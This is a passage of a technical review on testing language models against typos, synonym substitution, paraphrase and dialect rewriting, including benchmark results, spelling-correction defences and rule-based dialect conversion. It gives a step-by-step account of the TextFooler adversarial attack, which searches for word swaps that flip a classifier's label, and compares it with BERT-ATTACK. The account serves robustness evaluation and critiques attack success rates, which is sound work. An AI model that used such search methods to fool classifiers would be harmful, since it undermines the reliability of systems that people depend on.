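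A realistic generator also restricts the other operations. MULTYPO swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, because this slip tends to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. On an English keyboard, it can't swap any letters in "were", which the left hand types alone. It replaces letters only with those on neighbouring keys, which depend on the keyboard layout. "Noon" can become "moon" on an English keyboard, where N and M are side by side, but not on a French one, where M is farther away, on the row above.

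A typo can accidentally produce another real word, such as "moon", "weak" for "week" in the first section, or "Pairs" when two letters of "Paris" are swapped. Yu and colleagues guard against this by never changing a word's first letter and rejecting any replacement that spells another common French word.

Dropped accents and apostrophes need a separate list of exceptions. In French, dropping an accent turns "où" (where) into "ou" (or) and "sûr" (certain) into "sur" (on). Dropping the apostrophe from "d'eux" (of them) gives "deux" (two), which could add a number to a maths question. Yu and colleagues exclude these cases but allow milder changes, such as "divisé" (divided) becoming "divise" (divides), and rely on reviewers to catch any that matter in context.

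### How much of the damage comes from tokens

A typo breaks up familiar tokens and also changes the letters. Jain and colleagues compared typos with retokenization, their method of changing only how the text is split into tokens.

Their model, OLMo-2 7B, could process oddly split text very well. In one experiment, the prompt contained a Wikipedia passage with its words split in unusual ways, followed by the same passage split normally. The researchers measured the model's surprisal at each token of the second copy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The average was about 2.5 without the first copy and 0.06 with it, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 8 to 94 percent. The prompt stated that the two texts were identical, but the model could only use this if it could identify the words from their unusual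 pieces.

Odd splits still made it worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Jain and colleagues made 30 altered versions of each problem at each of five rates of alteration. They then asked how often at least one of k randomly chosen versions led to a working program. If c of a problem's n versions succeed, this is

pass(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Typos did better than retokenization for every k. Unaltered prompts did better than both, with variety coming from randomness in the model's output instead.

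Typos did less harm than retokenization, even though retokenization leaves the letters unchanged. The two methods broke up the prompts by different amounts. Retokenization picks at random from all the possible ways to split a word, many of which use lots of tiny pieces, and it produced the longest prompts. A typo changes one letter, and the tokenizer then splits the new word in its usual way. The methods could therefore give different results even if the changed text had little effect, so the difference doesn't support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that much of the effect of typos must come from the changed text.

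The measure is also a poor guide to robustness, because it rewards variety. A model that solves only 15 of 151 versions of a problem scores 10 percent for k = 1 but about 66 percent for k = 10.

The experiment shows that splitting text into unusual tokens can be enough to make a model fail, even when every letter is intact. The effect varies by model, and Qwen3-8B did almost as well with retokenized prompts as with ordinary ones. The letters must matter too, since even the byte-based model in the first section lost accuracy on noisy text. It is still unclear how much of the damage from an ordinary typo comes from the changed letters and how much from the changed tokens.

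### Synthetic and natural errors

Researchers have long worried that artificial typos might be a poor substitute for real ones. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) tested translation systems on artificially scrambled words and on real misspellings. Both made the translations much worse, and training on scrambled words did little to protect a system against real misspellings. Those systems are now obsolete, but the concern applies to any method of generating typos.

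MULTYPO draws on older studies of how people mistype, which found that longer words have more typos and that errors tend to fall in the middle or at the end of a word. To test whether MULTYPO's typos look natural, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 15 sentences with MULTYPO typos and 15 with random typos, made with the same operations but without regard to the keyboard. English raters judged an average of 10.0 of the MULTYPO sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. MULTYPO did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the random typos scored 6.6.

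These ratings show that MULTYPO's typos look more natural than random ones, but not that they look real, because the comparison included no sentences with real typos. Even in English, raters rejected a third of the MULTYPO sentences. This may be due more to the typo rates than to the typos themselves, since a third of the sentences had a rate of 70 percent, and few people send messages with that many typos.

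A second comparison did use real errors. Zhao and colleagues took misspellings from WikiTypos, a collection of corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, and inserted them into the test questions. They then ran Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in English, German, French and Hindi. These are its scores on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems:

| Typo rate | Random typos | Wikipedia errors | MULTYPO |
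|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40 percent | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70 percent | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

MULTYPO did the least damage of the three in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate, although Zhao and colleagues describe its effect as generally lying between those of random typos and Wikipedia errors. At the highest typo rate in the table, the Wikipedia errors did nearly as much damage as random typos and far more than MULTYPO. A tester who relies on MULTYPO could therefore underestimate the harm from real errors.

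There are at least two possible reasons for the gap. Some of the edits in WikiTypos replaced a word with one of a different meaning, so they aren't typos. People also make errors because they don't know how to spell a word, such as "definately", and a generator of key slips will never produce that error.

MULTYPO also covers only physical keyboards. People make different errors on phones, where autocorrect can replace a typo with a correctly spelled but wrong word. MULTYPO doesn't handle Chinese either. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so a realistic error would be a wrong character rather than a wrong letter.

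Some natural variation comes from habit rather than accident. French speakers often leave out accents and apostrophes in text messages and online, and may do so throughout a message. A generator that removes accents from a random tenth of the words doesn't imitate this habit well, but it makes dropped accents easy to compare with other errors.

### What typos cost current models

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) compared the effects of mistyping, doubling or removing a letter in 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in each question. They left the answer options unchanged and tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On clean text, the models averaged 59.4 percent on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their average accuracy drops, in percentage points, were as follows.

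| Operation | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped letter | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Removed letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Doubling a letter did about half as much damage as removing one. Both edits usually break the word's token, but doubling keeps all the original letters in order. The difference is indirect evidence that broken tokens cause only part of the damage.

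The drops at 10 percent are small enough for chance to matter. When Kodavali and Singh regenerated the data with three random seeds, MMLU scores had average standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points. A one-point drop for a single model therefore means little, although the average over twelve models is more reliable.

Typos can also change which model scores higher. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 68.7 percent on clean MMLU questions, and Gemma 7B scored 61.8. With half the words mistyped, they scored 58.1 and 58.3. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models are fragile because they were trained on synthetic and heavily filtered text, which would contain few typos. The evidence is mixed. The larger Phi-4 dropped more than any other model on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, but its 6.8-point drop on MMLU was close to the average.

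In LANTERN, typos had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions overshadows the typos. A simpler explanation is that most of the models were close to guessing. Their scores without typos ranged from 24 to 41 percent on questions with four options, so they had little accuracy to lose.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, two small Gemma models appeared to improve when typos were added. Gemma 2 2B rose from 7.4 percent on clean questions to 22.2 percent when a tenth of the words had typos. The clean score is worse than guessing among ten options, which suggests a fault in the clean run, perhaps in how the software extracted the answers. Kodavali and Singh count the increase as robustness, but typos don't add to a model's knowledge. The other ten models lost an average of 3.7 points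 when half the words had typos.

#### Reasoning tasks

LANTERN is from 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 somewhat newer models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, at typo rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent. At 10 percent, the Qwen models' score on inference between sentences barely changed, but their reading comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45. Maths scores fell more at the higher rates. The Qwen average on MGSM fell from about 40 to 27 at 70 percent, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models' average fell from about 48 to 33 at 40 percent.

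This agrees with Gan and colleagues (2024), who showed in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* that typos chosen to do damage can disrupt a model's reasoning. The newer models lose accuracy even when the typos aren't chosen that way. Zhao and colleagues found the same decline on much harder competition maths, 60 problems from the American AIME exams of 2025 and 2026. On these problems they tested only small Qwen3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

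Part of the difference between tasks comes from how they are scored. Random guessing gets about a third of the inference questions right, because each has only three possible answers, whereas scores on maths problems without answer options can fall almost to zero. So a larger drop in maths does not by itself prove that typos interfere more with reasoning than with reading.

#### Size, training and language

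In some model families, larger models are more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 10 percent, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9 percent of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7 percent. The Qwen3 models showed no such trend, losing 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent from smallest to largest. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores but did not make it more robust. Putting more worked examples in the prompt did not improve robustness either.

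None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems. Brittlebench tested two commercial models from 2025 and found that typos and other word-level edits lowered their scores.

The effect also varies by language. The table shows how much of their clean score the models lost at a typo rate of 10 percent, averaged over all tasks. A negative number means the score rose.

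| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data, and that English is consistently among the best. Most of the table supports the first claim, although Gemma lost nothing in Greek. The second doesn't hold for Qwen, which lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The set of tasks also varies by language, which may explain some of the differences.

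### Correcting the spelling first

One defence is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the model. Pruthi and colleagues did this in 2019 by putting a word-recognition program in front of BERT.

Newer models have less to gain from spelling correction. Yu and colleagues took French multiple-choice questions and dropped apostrophes in about 5 percent of words, or dropped accents or mistyped letters in about 10 percent. They ran the altered questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and compared six models on 3,360 questions. The first three columns of numbers below give accuracy in percent. An answer counts as repaired if it was wrong before correction and right afterwards, and as spoiled if it was right before and wrong afterwards.

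| Model | Clean | With errors | After correction | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96 | 72.17 | 73.10 | 83 | 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39 | 77.08 | 77.86 | 73 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65 | 79.97 | 80.30 | 64 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.41 | 61.07 | 61.70 | 146 | 125 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.86 | 74.70 | 74.91 | 87 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.66 | 78.04 | 78.27 | 64 | 56 |

The errors lowered the models' scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and mistyped letters had the largest effect. Correcting the errors recovered about a fifth to three fifths of the loss. These gains are small, and the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero for Qwen3-32B and the two smaller Gemma models.

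Across the six models, correction repaired 517 answers and spoiled 413. Most of the spoiled answers probably weren't caused by checker mistakes. The original errors had turned about 436 wrong answers into right ones by luck, and restoring the original wording also reverses those changes. This is an inference from how close 413 is to 436, since Yu and colleagues don't trace individual answers through all three versions.

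Clean text gives a better measure of the checker's own mistakes because it contains no added errors. When Yu and colleagues ran LanguageTool on the clean questions, 24 of about 20,000 answers changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, so false corrections were rare in this test.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the program was limited to the kinds of error that the researchers had put in. It accepted a suggestion only if it restored an apostrophe or accent or replaced a single letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and it never changed the first letter of a word. Real users also leave out letters, run words together and misspell words by ear. A checker that accepted more kinds of suggestion would catch more of these errors, but would also be more likely to "correct" surnames, technical terms and product codes. And a simple dictionary check can't catch "moon"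 typed for "noon", since both are correctly spelled.

If a product corrects spelling before it calls the model, the tester should leave the corrector on. The test should include both clean text and text with typos, since false corrections are easiest to spot in clean text.

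## Word substitution and paraphrase

A typo usually leaves a word that looks wrong, so a reader or a spelling checker can repair it. Word substitution and paraphrase produce correctly spelled text that may differ in meaning from the original. A program that swaps words needs a source of substitutes, and each common source tends to introduce a different kind of error.

### Where substitutes come from

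The simplest source of substitutes is WordNet, a large database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms. Its typical error is a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets, and a simple program can't tell which meaning the writer intended. For the sentence "The film has an expensive cast", WordNet correctly lists "movie" as a synonym of "film". But one of the sets for "cast" contains "plaster cast", so a random choice can produce "The film has an expensive plaster cast".

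Another source of substitutes is word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which words appear. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a word's nearest neighbours make plausible substitutes. But antonyms also appear in similar contexts, since people write about expensive and cheap hotels in much the same way. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. They are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which reverse the meaning.

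Counter-fitting is their repair. Let d be the distance between two words, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The method adjusts all the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- for each known pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles
- for each known pair of synonyms, max(0, d), which pulls them together
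- for each pair of words that started out close, max(0, new d − old d), which stops old neighbours from drifting apart

WordNet and a database of paraphrases supplied the known pairs, 12,802 of antonyms and 31,828 of synonyms. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" is a verb and doesn't fit the sentence, and "an overpriced cast" adds a complaint not in the original. Counter-fitting also misses some pairs. In a second set of vectors, it corrected the false similarity between "sunset" and "sunrise" but not between "groom" and "bride".

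The third source is a masked language model such as BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. Its suggestions fit the context but may not mean the same thing as the original word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "I like the cat", where "dog" is just as fluent if "cat" is hidden. The paper's method reduces this problem by leaving the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions.

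BERT can't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks antonyms are removed with a dictionary. Inference tasks need the same filter, because replacing "awake" with "asleep" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

| Source | Reasonable result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | The movie has an expensive cast. | The film has an expensive plaster cast. |
| Ordinary word vectors | The film has a costly cast. | The film has an inexpensive cast. |
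| Counter-fitted vectors | The film has a pricey cast. | The film has an afford cast. |
| Masked language model | The film has a costly cast. | The film has an excellent cast. |

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes a trade-off between the last two sources. Counter-fitted vectors tend to give true synonyms but don't take the rest of the sentence into account, while a masked model gives words that fit the sentence but often change its meaning.

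A large language model can account for both at once. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with suitable synonyms, keep technical terms, and return a list of its substitutions with each text. A reviewer can use the list to check individual swaps without comparing two whole passages, although some substitutions may still be poor.

### TextFooler, step by step

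A tester can choose substitutes at random or search for ones that cause errors. The best-known search is TextFooler, which produced the "sappy motorbike" example in the first section. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can see a classifier's probability for each label but not its internal workings. It works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label falls. This is the word's importance. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
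2. Rank the words by importance and drop very common ones such as "the".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a sentence-comparison model scores the new sentence as too different.
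5. Run the classifier on every version that is left. If any version flips the answer, keep the flipping version most similar to the original and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability the most and move to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Suppose a classifier gives "a warm and funny film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting "funny" lowers this to 0.60 and deleting "warm" lowers it to 0.80, so TextFooler starts with "funny". It tries "amusing" (0.88), "comical" (0.81) and "humorous" (0.74). None of them changes the predicted label, so it keeps "humorous", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "warm". Replacing "warm" with "toasty" gives 0.66, and replacing it with "lukewarm" gives 0.31, which changes the label to negative. TextFooler stops and reports "a lukewarm and humorous film" as a success.

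The numbers are invented, but the flip is as doubtful as the one in the motorbike example, because "lukewarm" matches the wrong sense of "warm" and makes the review less favourable. If a candidate list contains 49 good synonyms and one bad one, the search is likely to pick the bad one, because changing the meaning of a text is an effective way to change the model's answer.

The filter in step 4 should catch such cases, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the text, the filter compares each candidate sentence with the original, while in the pseudocode it compares the candidate with the sentence as edited so far. The second version is weaker because several small shifts can each pass and still add up to a large one. A later section covers similarity thresholds and how human raters judged the output.

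TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9 to 13.6 percent by changing an average of 6.1 percent of the words. BERT-ATTACK, which works similarly but takes its substitutes from a masked language model, lowered it to 11.4 percent by changing 4.4 percent of the words. TextFooler lowered accuracy more on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs for inference, when the attacks edited the second sentence of each pair. BERT's accuracy fell to 4.0 percent under TextFooler and 7.4 percent under BERT-ATTACK.

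### Why the success rate is not a user's failure rate

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler, which ranks words to choose which ones to change, with a version that chooses them at random. Both versions changed the same share of words. BERT's accuracies are given below in percent.

| Task | Clean | Random words | Ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
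| SNLI inference | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |

Choosing at random which words to replace removed most of the damage on the first two tasks and nearly two thirds of it on the third. The random condition is still harsher than ordinary rewording, because the program picked the most harmful substitute for each word. A fully random test would probably have shown smaller drops.

Studies with fully random substitution usually set a replacement rate and find that performance declines gradually. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) replaced a set percentage of eligible words with WordNet synonyms to test whether light editing could hide machine-written text from a detector. The detector's accuracy fell gradually as the rate rose. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026)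 used rates of 30, 50 and 100 percent. The classifiers' performance curves partly overlapped at 30 percent and separated at the higher rates, where an ordinary classifier's performance fell the most. A rate of 100 percent is useful for comparing classifiers but produces unrealistic text.

TextFooler also needs far more access to the model than an ordinary user has. It queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per IMDB review and used the probability BERT returned each time, whereas a user asks a question once or perhaps twice.

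The resulting texts are mostly hard only for the model they were built to fool. Jin and colleagues gave the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to two older, weaker classifiers, which still got 84.1 and 85.1 percent of them right. This suggests that the new wording had not made the reviews harder in general. Altered SNLI texts fooled other models more often, with two models getting only 55 and 58 percent right. SNLI's sentences are short, so a model has fewer other clues and a swapped word is more likely to change the correct answer.

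### Ways to generate a paraphrase

Synonym swaps keep the sentence structure, but people expressing the same thought usually structure their sentences differently. Three common automated methods rewrite text more freely.

Back-translation paraphrases a text by machine-translating it into another language and back. Different intermediate languages give different paraphrases. The errors come from distinctions that the intermediate language doesn't make. Turkish, for example, uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a sentence about a woman can come back as one about a man. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), that turned back-translated paraphrases into general rewriting rules. Rules are easier to inspect than paraphrases because a reviewer can remove all of a bad rule's results by rejecting the rule.

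In syntax-controlled rewriting, the generator receives a sentence and a target structure, such as a question beginning with a prepositional phrase. This lets the tester control what changes, but some sentences don't suit some structures, and the generator may add or drop content to make them fit. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, judge that sentence-level attacks usually produce poor text because they have too few constraints on structure and meaning. They instead remove one phrase at a time, let a language model fill the gap, and leave the rest of the sentence intact.

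Prompting a language model is now the easiest way to generate paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of 53,966 benchmark questions. The model refused 31 questions, or about 0.06 percent, typically because they contained explicit language or similar content. Its instructions were to preserve the meaning, keep questions as questions, and complete sentence fragments naturally, so the paraphrases were tidier than some of the originals.

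### Kinds of rewriting

"Paraphrase" can refer to several kinds of change. The table applies them to a search query from *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025). The change-of-register example also comes from that paper, and the last row condenses a much longer example.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | when does the cannes film festival take place |
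| Lexical | when does the cannes film festival happen |
| Syntactic | the cannes film festival takes place when |
| Free | what are the dates of the film festival in cannes |
| Register | When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held? |
| Added text | I'm curious about Cannes, a renowned celebration of cinema. When does the festival take place? |

A lexical rewrite changes words and keeps the sentence structure, while a syntactic rewrite changes the structure and keeps most of the words. The syntactic changes in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* include making active sentences passive and using extraposition, which turns "That the film lost money surprised nobody" into "It surprised nobody that the film lost money". Testing the two kinds separately can show whether a model depends on particular words or on their order. A free rewrite changes both words and structure, so it resembles what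 another person might write, but a model's failure on it is harder to diagnose.

Register is a text's level of formality or social style. Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, had language models rewrite questions about social situations in registers associated with different ages and genders, and found a significant effect on performance. A model's imitation of a teenager may reflect stereotypes more than how teenagers write, so the result is better evidence about register in general than about any group of users.

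Adding irrelevant text tests whether the model gets distracted. It isn't really a paraphrase, because the question stays the same and new claims appear beside it. The tester must check that the additions don't give away the answer or change the question's meaning. Rewording the instructions around a question belongs under prompt format.

### How much paraphrases lower accuracy

Published effects range from almost nothing to about 10 points. *Say It Another Way* (2025) compares nine models on original MMLU questions and on controlled and uncontrolled paraphrases of them. Gemma 3 12B scored 56.7 percent on the originals, 55.5 on the controlled paraphrases and 54.3 on the uncontrolled. Llama 3 8B scored 46.6, 45.1 and 44.8. Most of the other changes were smaller, but six of the nine models scored close to chance even on the originals.

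*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found larger effects on the ARC science questions. Model-written paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by 6 to 10 points. Some answers also changed from wrong to right.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded student answers after a program had altered them. Paraphrasing made little difference and sometimes slightly improved agreement with the correct grades. Synonym substitution did the most damage, more than typos. In one kind of failure, the new word changed the answer's meaning or broke its grammar, and the grader marked the answer wrong. The grader may have been right to do so, in which case the test should not have counted these as failures.

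### Why model-written paraphrases may be an easy test

Language models tend to rewrite text into standard prose that they handle well. Perplexity, a common measure of how predictable a text is to a model, is e raised to the average surprisal per token, so lower values mean more predictable text. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones.

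*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three commercial models rewrite personal narratives and used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure perplexity. Average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) also reports a large fall when a LLaMA model rephrased texts. Synonym swaps chosen by a search algorithm raise perplexity instead. Lei and colleagues found that TextFooler raised it from 51.5 to 101.1 on Yelp reviews and from 62.8 to 339.0 on news items.

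Rewriting also makes texts more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Reddit posts and scientific papers varied less in complexity after language models rewrote them. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used a classifier to predict an author's native language from English academic writing. The classifier did worse after GPT-4o rewrote the texts and tended to label them as American English. A test built from such paraphrases could therefore lack the unusual phrasing that a model most needs to handle.

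The usual way of selecting paraphrases may make the test even easier. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) argues that researchers mostly build paraphrases to preserve meaning and add variety, without looking for wordings that expose errors. A similarity filter also discards the paraphrases least similar to the original, which may include correct rewrites that share few words with it. TextFooler, by contrast, searches only for wordings that cause errors.

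#### The retrieval study

Perçin and colleagues compared the effects of rewriting queries and adding typos to the same queries in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to answer. GPT-4o rewrote each query five times in a more formal tone, five times with redundant information and five times with added ambiguity. A typo generator changed 10 or 25 percent of the words by simulating hits on neighbouring keys.

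All three kinds of rewrite were easier for GPT-2 Large to predict than the original queries, and the queries with typos were harder. One possible reason is that rewriting can add capitals and punctuation. In the Cannes example, the original query is in lower case without a question mark, and the formal rewrite corrects both. Length may also contribute, because the redundant rewrites are much longer and later words are usually easier to predict than the first few.

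The table gives Recall@5, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top five results. BGE compares learned vectors of queries and documents, while BM25 matches their words. HotpotQA and NQ contain general questions answerable from Wikipedia, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Questions and search program | Original | Formal | Redundant | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
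|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| NQ, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| NQ, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

The formal rewrite is the closest of the three to a pure paraphrase, and it usually did the least harm. It did less harm than 10 percent typos in eleven of the twelve combinations of questions and search programs. This fits the idea that model-written paraphrases are an easy test.

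But perplexity can't be the whole explanation. The ambiguous rewrites also had lower perplexity than the originals, yet they did about as much damage as 10 percent typos. Perçin and colleagues conclude that the losses don't come from how natural the text is, as measured by a language model. The ambiguous rewrites are also a poor test of paraphrase, because the prompt told GPT-4o to make it unclear how to answer the question.

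The researchers also conclude that word-matching search copes better with typos than vector search does. That holds on HotpotQA, but on BioASQ the version of BM25 in the table lost more than BGE at both typo rates. Typos caused large losses when the language model answered from memory, but giving it the correct documents mostly reversed the losses at the 10 percent rate.

#### Paraphrases by people

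People who want to know the same thing leave out words, use local names, add background they think matters and sometimes ask a slightly different question, so their wordings differ from a set of polished paraphrases of one sentence. People also revise differently from models. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models asked to improve arguments shortened them by an average of 5 to 37 percent, whereas the human writers had revised theirs in response to expert feedback.

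This evidence is about how models change text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose on human paraphrases. A direct test would give the same model human and model-written paraphrases of the same questions. The Quora pairs from the CheckList study are one source of human wording, since different users typed the duplicates. A tester can also describe a situation and ask several people what they would type, without showing them the original question. Human paraphrases cost more. They also need a stricter check, because people are more likely than a carefully instructed model to change the question by accident.

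### Typos, synonyms and paraphrase in generated text

Most of the results so far come from tasks with short answers. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested summaries, where a changed input can alter one fact and leave the rest intact. They trained three language models to summarise news or biomedical articles, using several methods meant to improve robustness. In separate conditions, they then altered the articles by swapping letters and deleting some words, by replacing selected words with synonyms, or by rewriting the text with a paraphrasing model.

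The table shows results for SMART, an established robustness method. The difference score is 1 minus the BERTScore between the summaries of the clean and altered articles. BERTScore is an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The ROUGE-L columns show the percentage change in the summary's word overlap with a human reference. The published figures don't show whether the overlap rose or fell.

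| Model and articles | Difference: typos | Difference: synonyms | Difference: paraphrase | ROUGE-L: typos | ROUGE-L: synonyms | ROUGE-L: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| BART, XSum news | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| T5, PubMed | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B, PubMed | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 8.9% | 5.9% | 22.2% |

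Paraphrasing changed the summaries most in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and training method. Typos and deletions came second in nine. The effect on ROUGE-L was often tiny by comparison. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, paraphrasing changed the summaries a lot, but they overlapped with the references almost as much as before. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a large difference between two outputs doesn't mean that the second is worse.

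The results don't establish that paraphrase is inherently harder than typos. The paper gives no edit rates, and a paraphraser that rewrites a whole article changes far more than a program that replaces selected words. The first condition is also hard to interpret because it combines typos with word deletion, which can remove facts that the summary needs.

Li, Wang and colleagues also propose a training method, S²R². It splits the clean and perturbed outputs into segments at punctuation marks and pairs segments with similar internal representations. It then penalises both the average difference between paired segments and the largest differences. Penalising the largest differences is sensible, since a medical summary can keep nearly all its wording and still name the wrong disease.

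They report that the method reduced BART's average ROUGE-L change on CNN/DailyMail by 81 percent compared with SMART. That figure uses an average change of 0.0012, but the three published changes average 0.0026. The lower average results if gains on some perturbations cancel losses on others. With the higher average, the reduction is about 60 percent. All the reported measures score whole summaries, so they can't show which segments degraded or whether the method protected the important ones.

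## Dialect transformations

Unlike paraphrases by language models, which tend toward standard prose, dialect transformations move text away from it. Most of the research is about African American English, which some papers call African American Vernacular English or African American Language. This dialect has its own consistent grammar. For instance, "be" in "he be walking to school" means that he does this regularly, so the sentence is not a faulty version of "he is walking to school".

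A tester can produce dialect text by applying grammatical rules, by prompting a language model or by paying speakers to rewrite it. The choice of method can change the test result, and in one study it reversed the direction of the effect for some models.

### Converting grammar by rule

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 11 features of African American English and applied them to GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. A parser first labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. Each rule then rewrites the places where speakers could use its feature. Here are three of the rules applied to "Maria's brother is late and he doesn't have a ticket."

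| Rule | What the program looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the possessive ending | a possessive 's | Maria brother is late and he doesn't have a ticket. |
| Drop the linking verb | "is" or "are" in the present tense | Maria's brother late and he doesn't have a ticket. |
| Negative concord | a negated verb with an indefinite object | Maria's brother is late and he doesn't have no ticket. |
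| All three | | Maria brother late and he doesn't have no ticket. |

The parse helps prevent rules from applying where they shouldn't. For example, the negative concord rule doesn't change "He doesn't have the ticket" because the object is definite. But the parse doesn't catch every exception, so the possessive rule can turn the brand name Reese's Pieces into "Reese Pieces".

Ziems and colleagues also replaced words and spellings, such as "sister" with "sista". They built a dictionary of these replacements by comparing word vectors learned from tweets, then filtered it by hand to 1,988 pairs.

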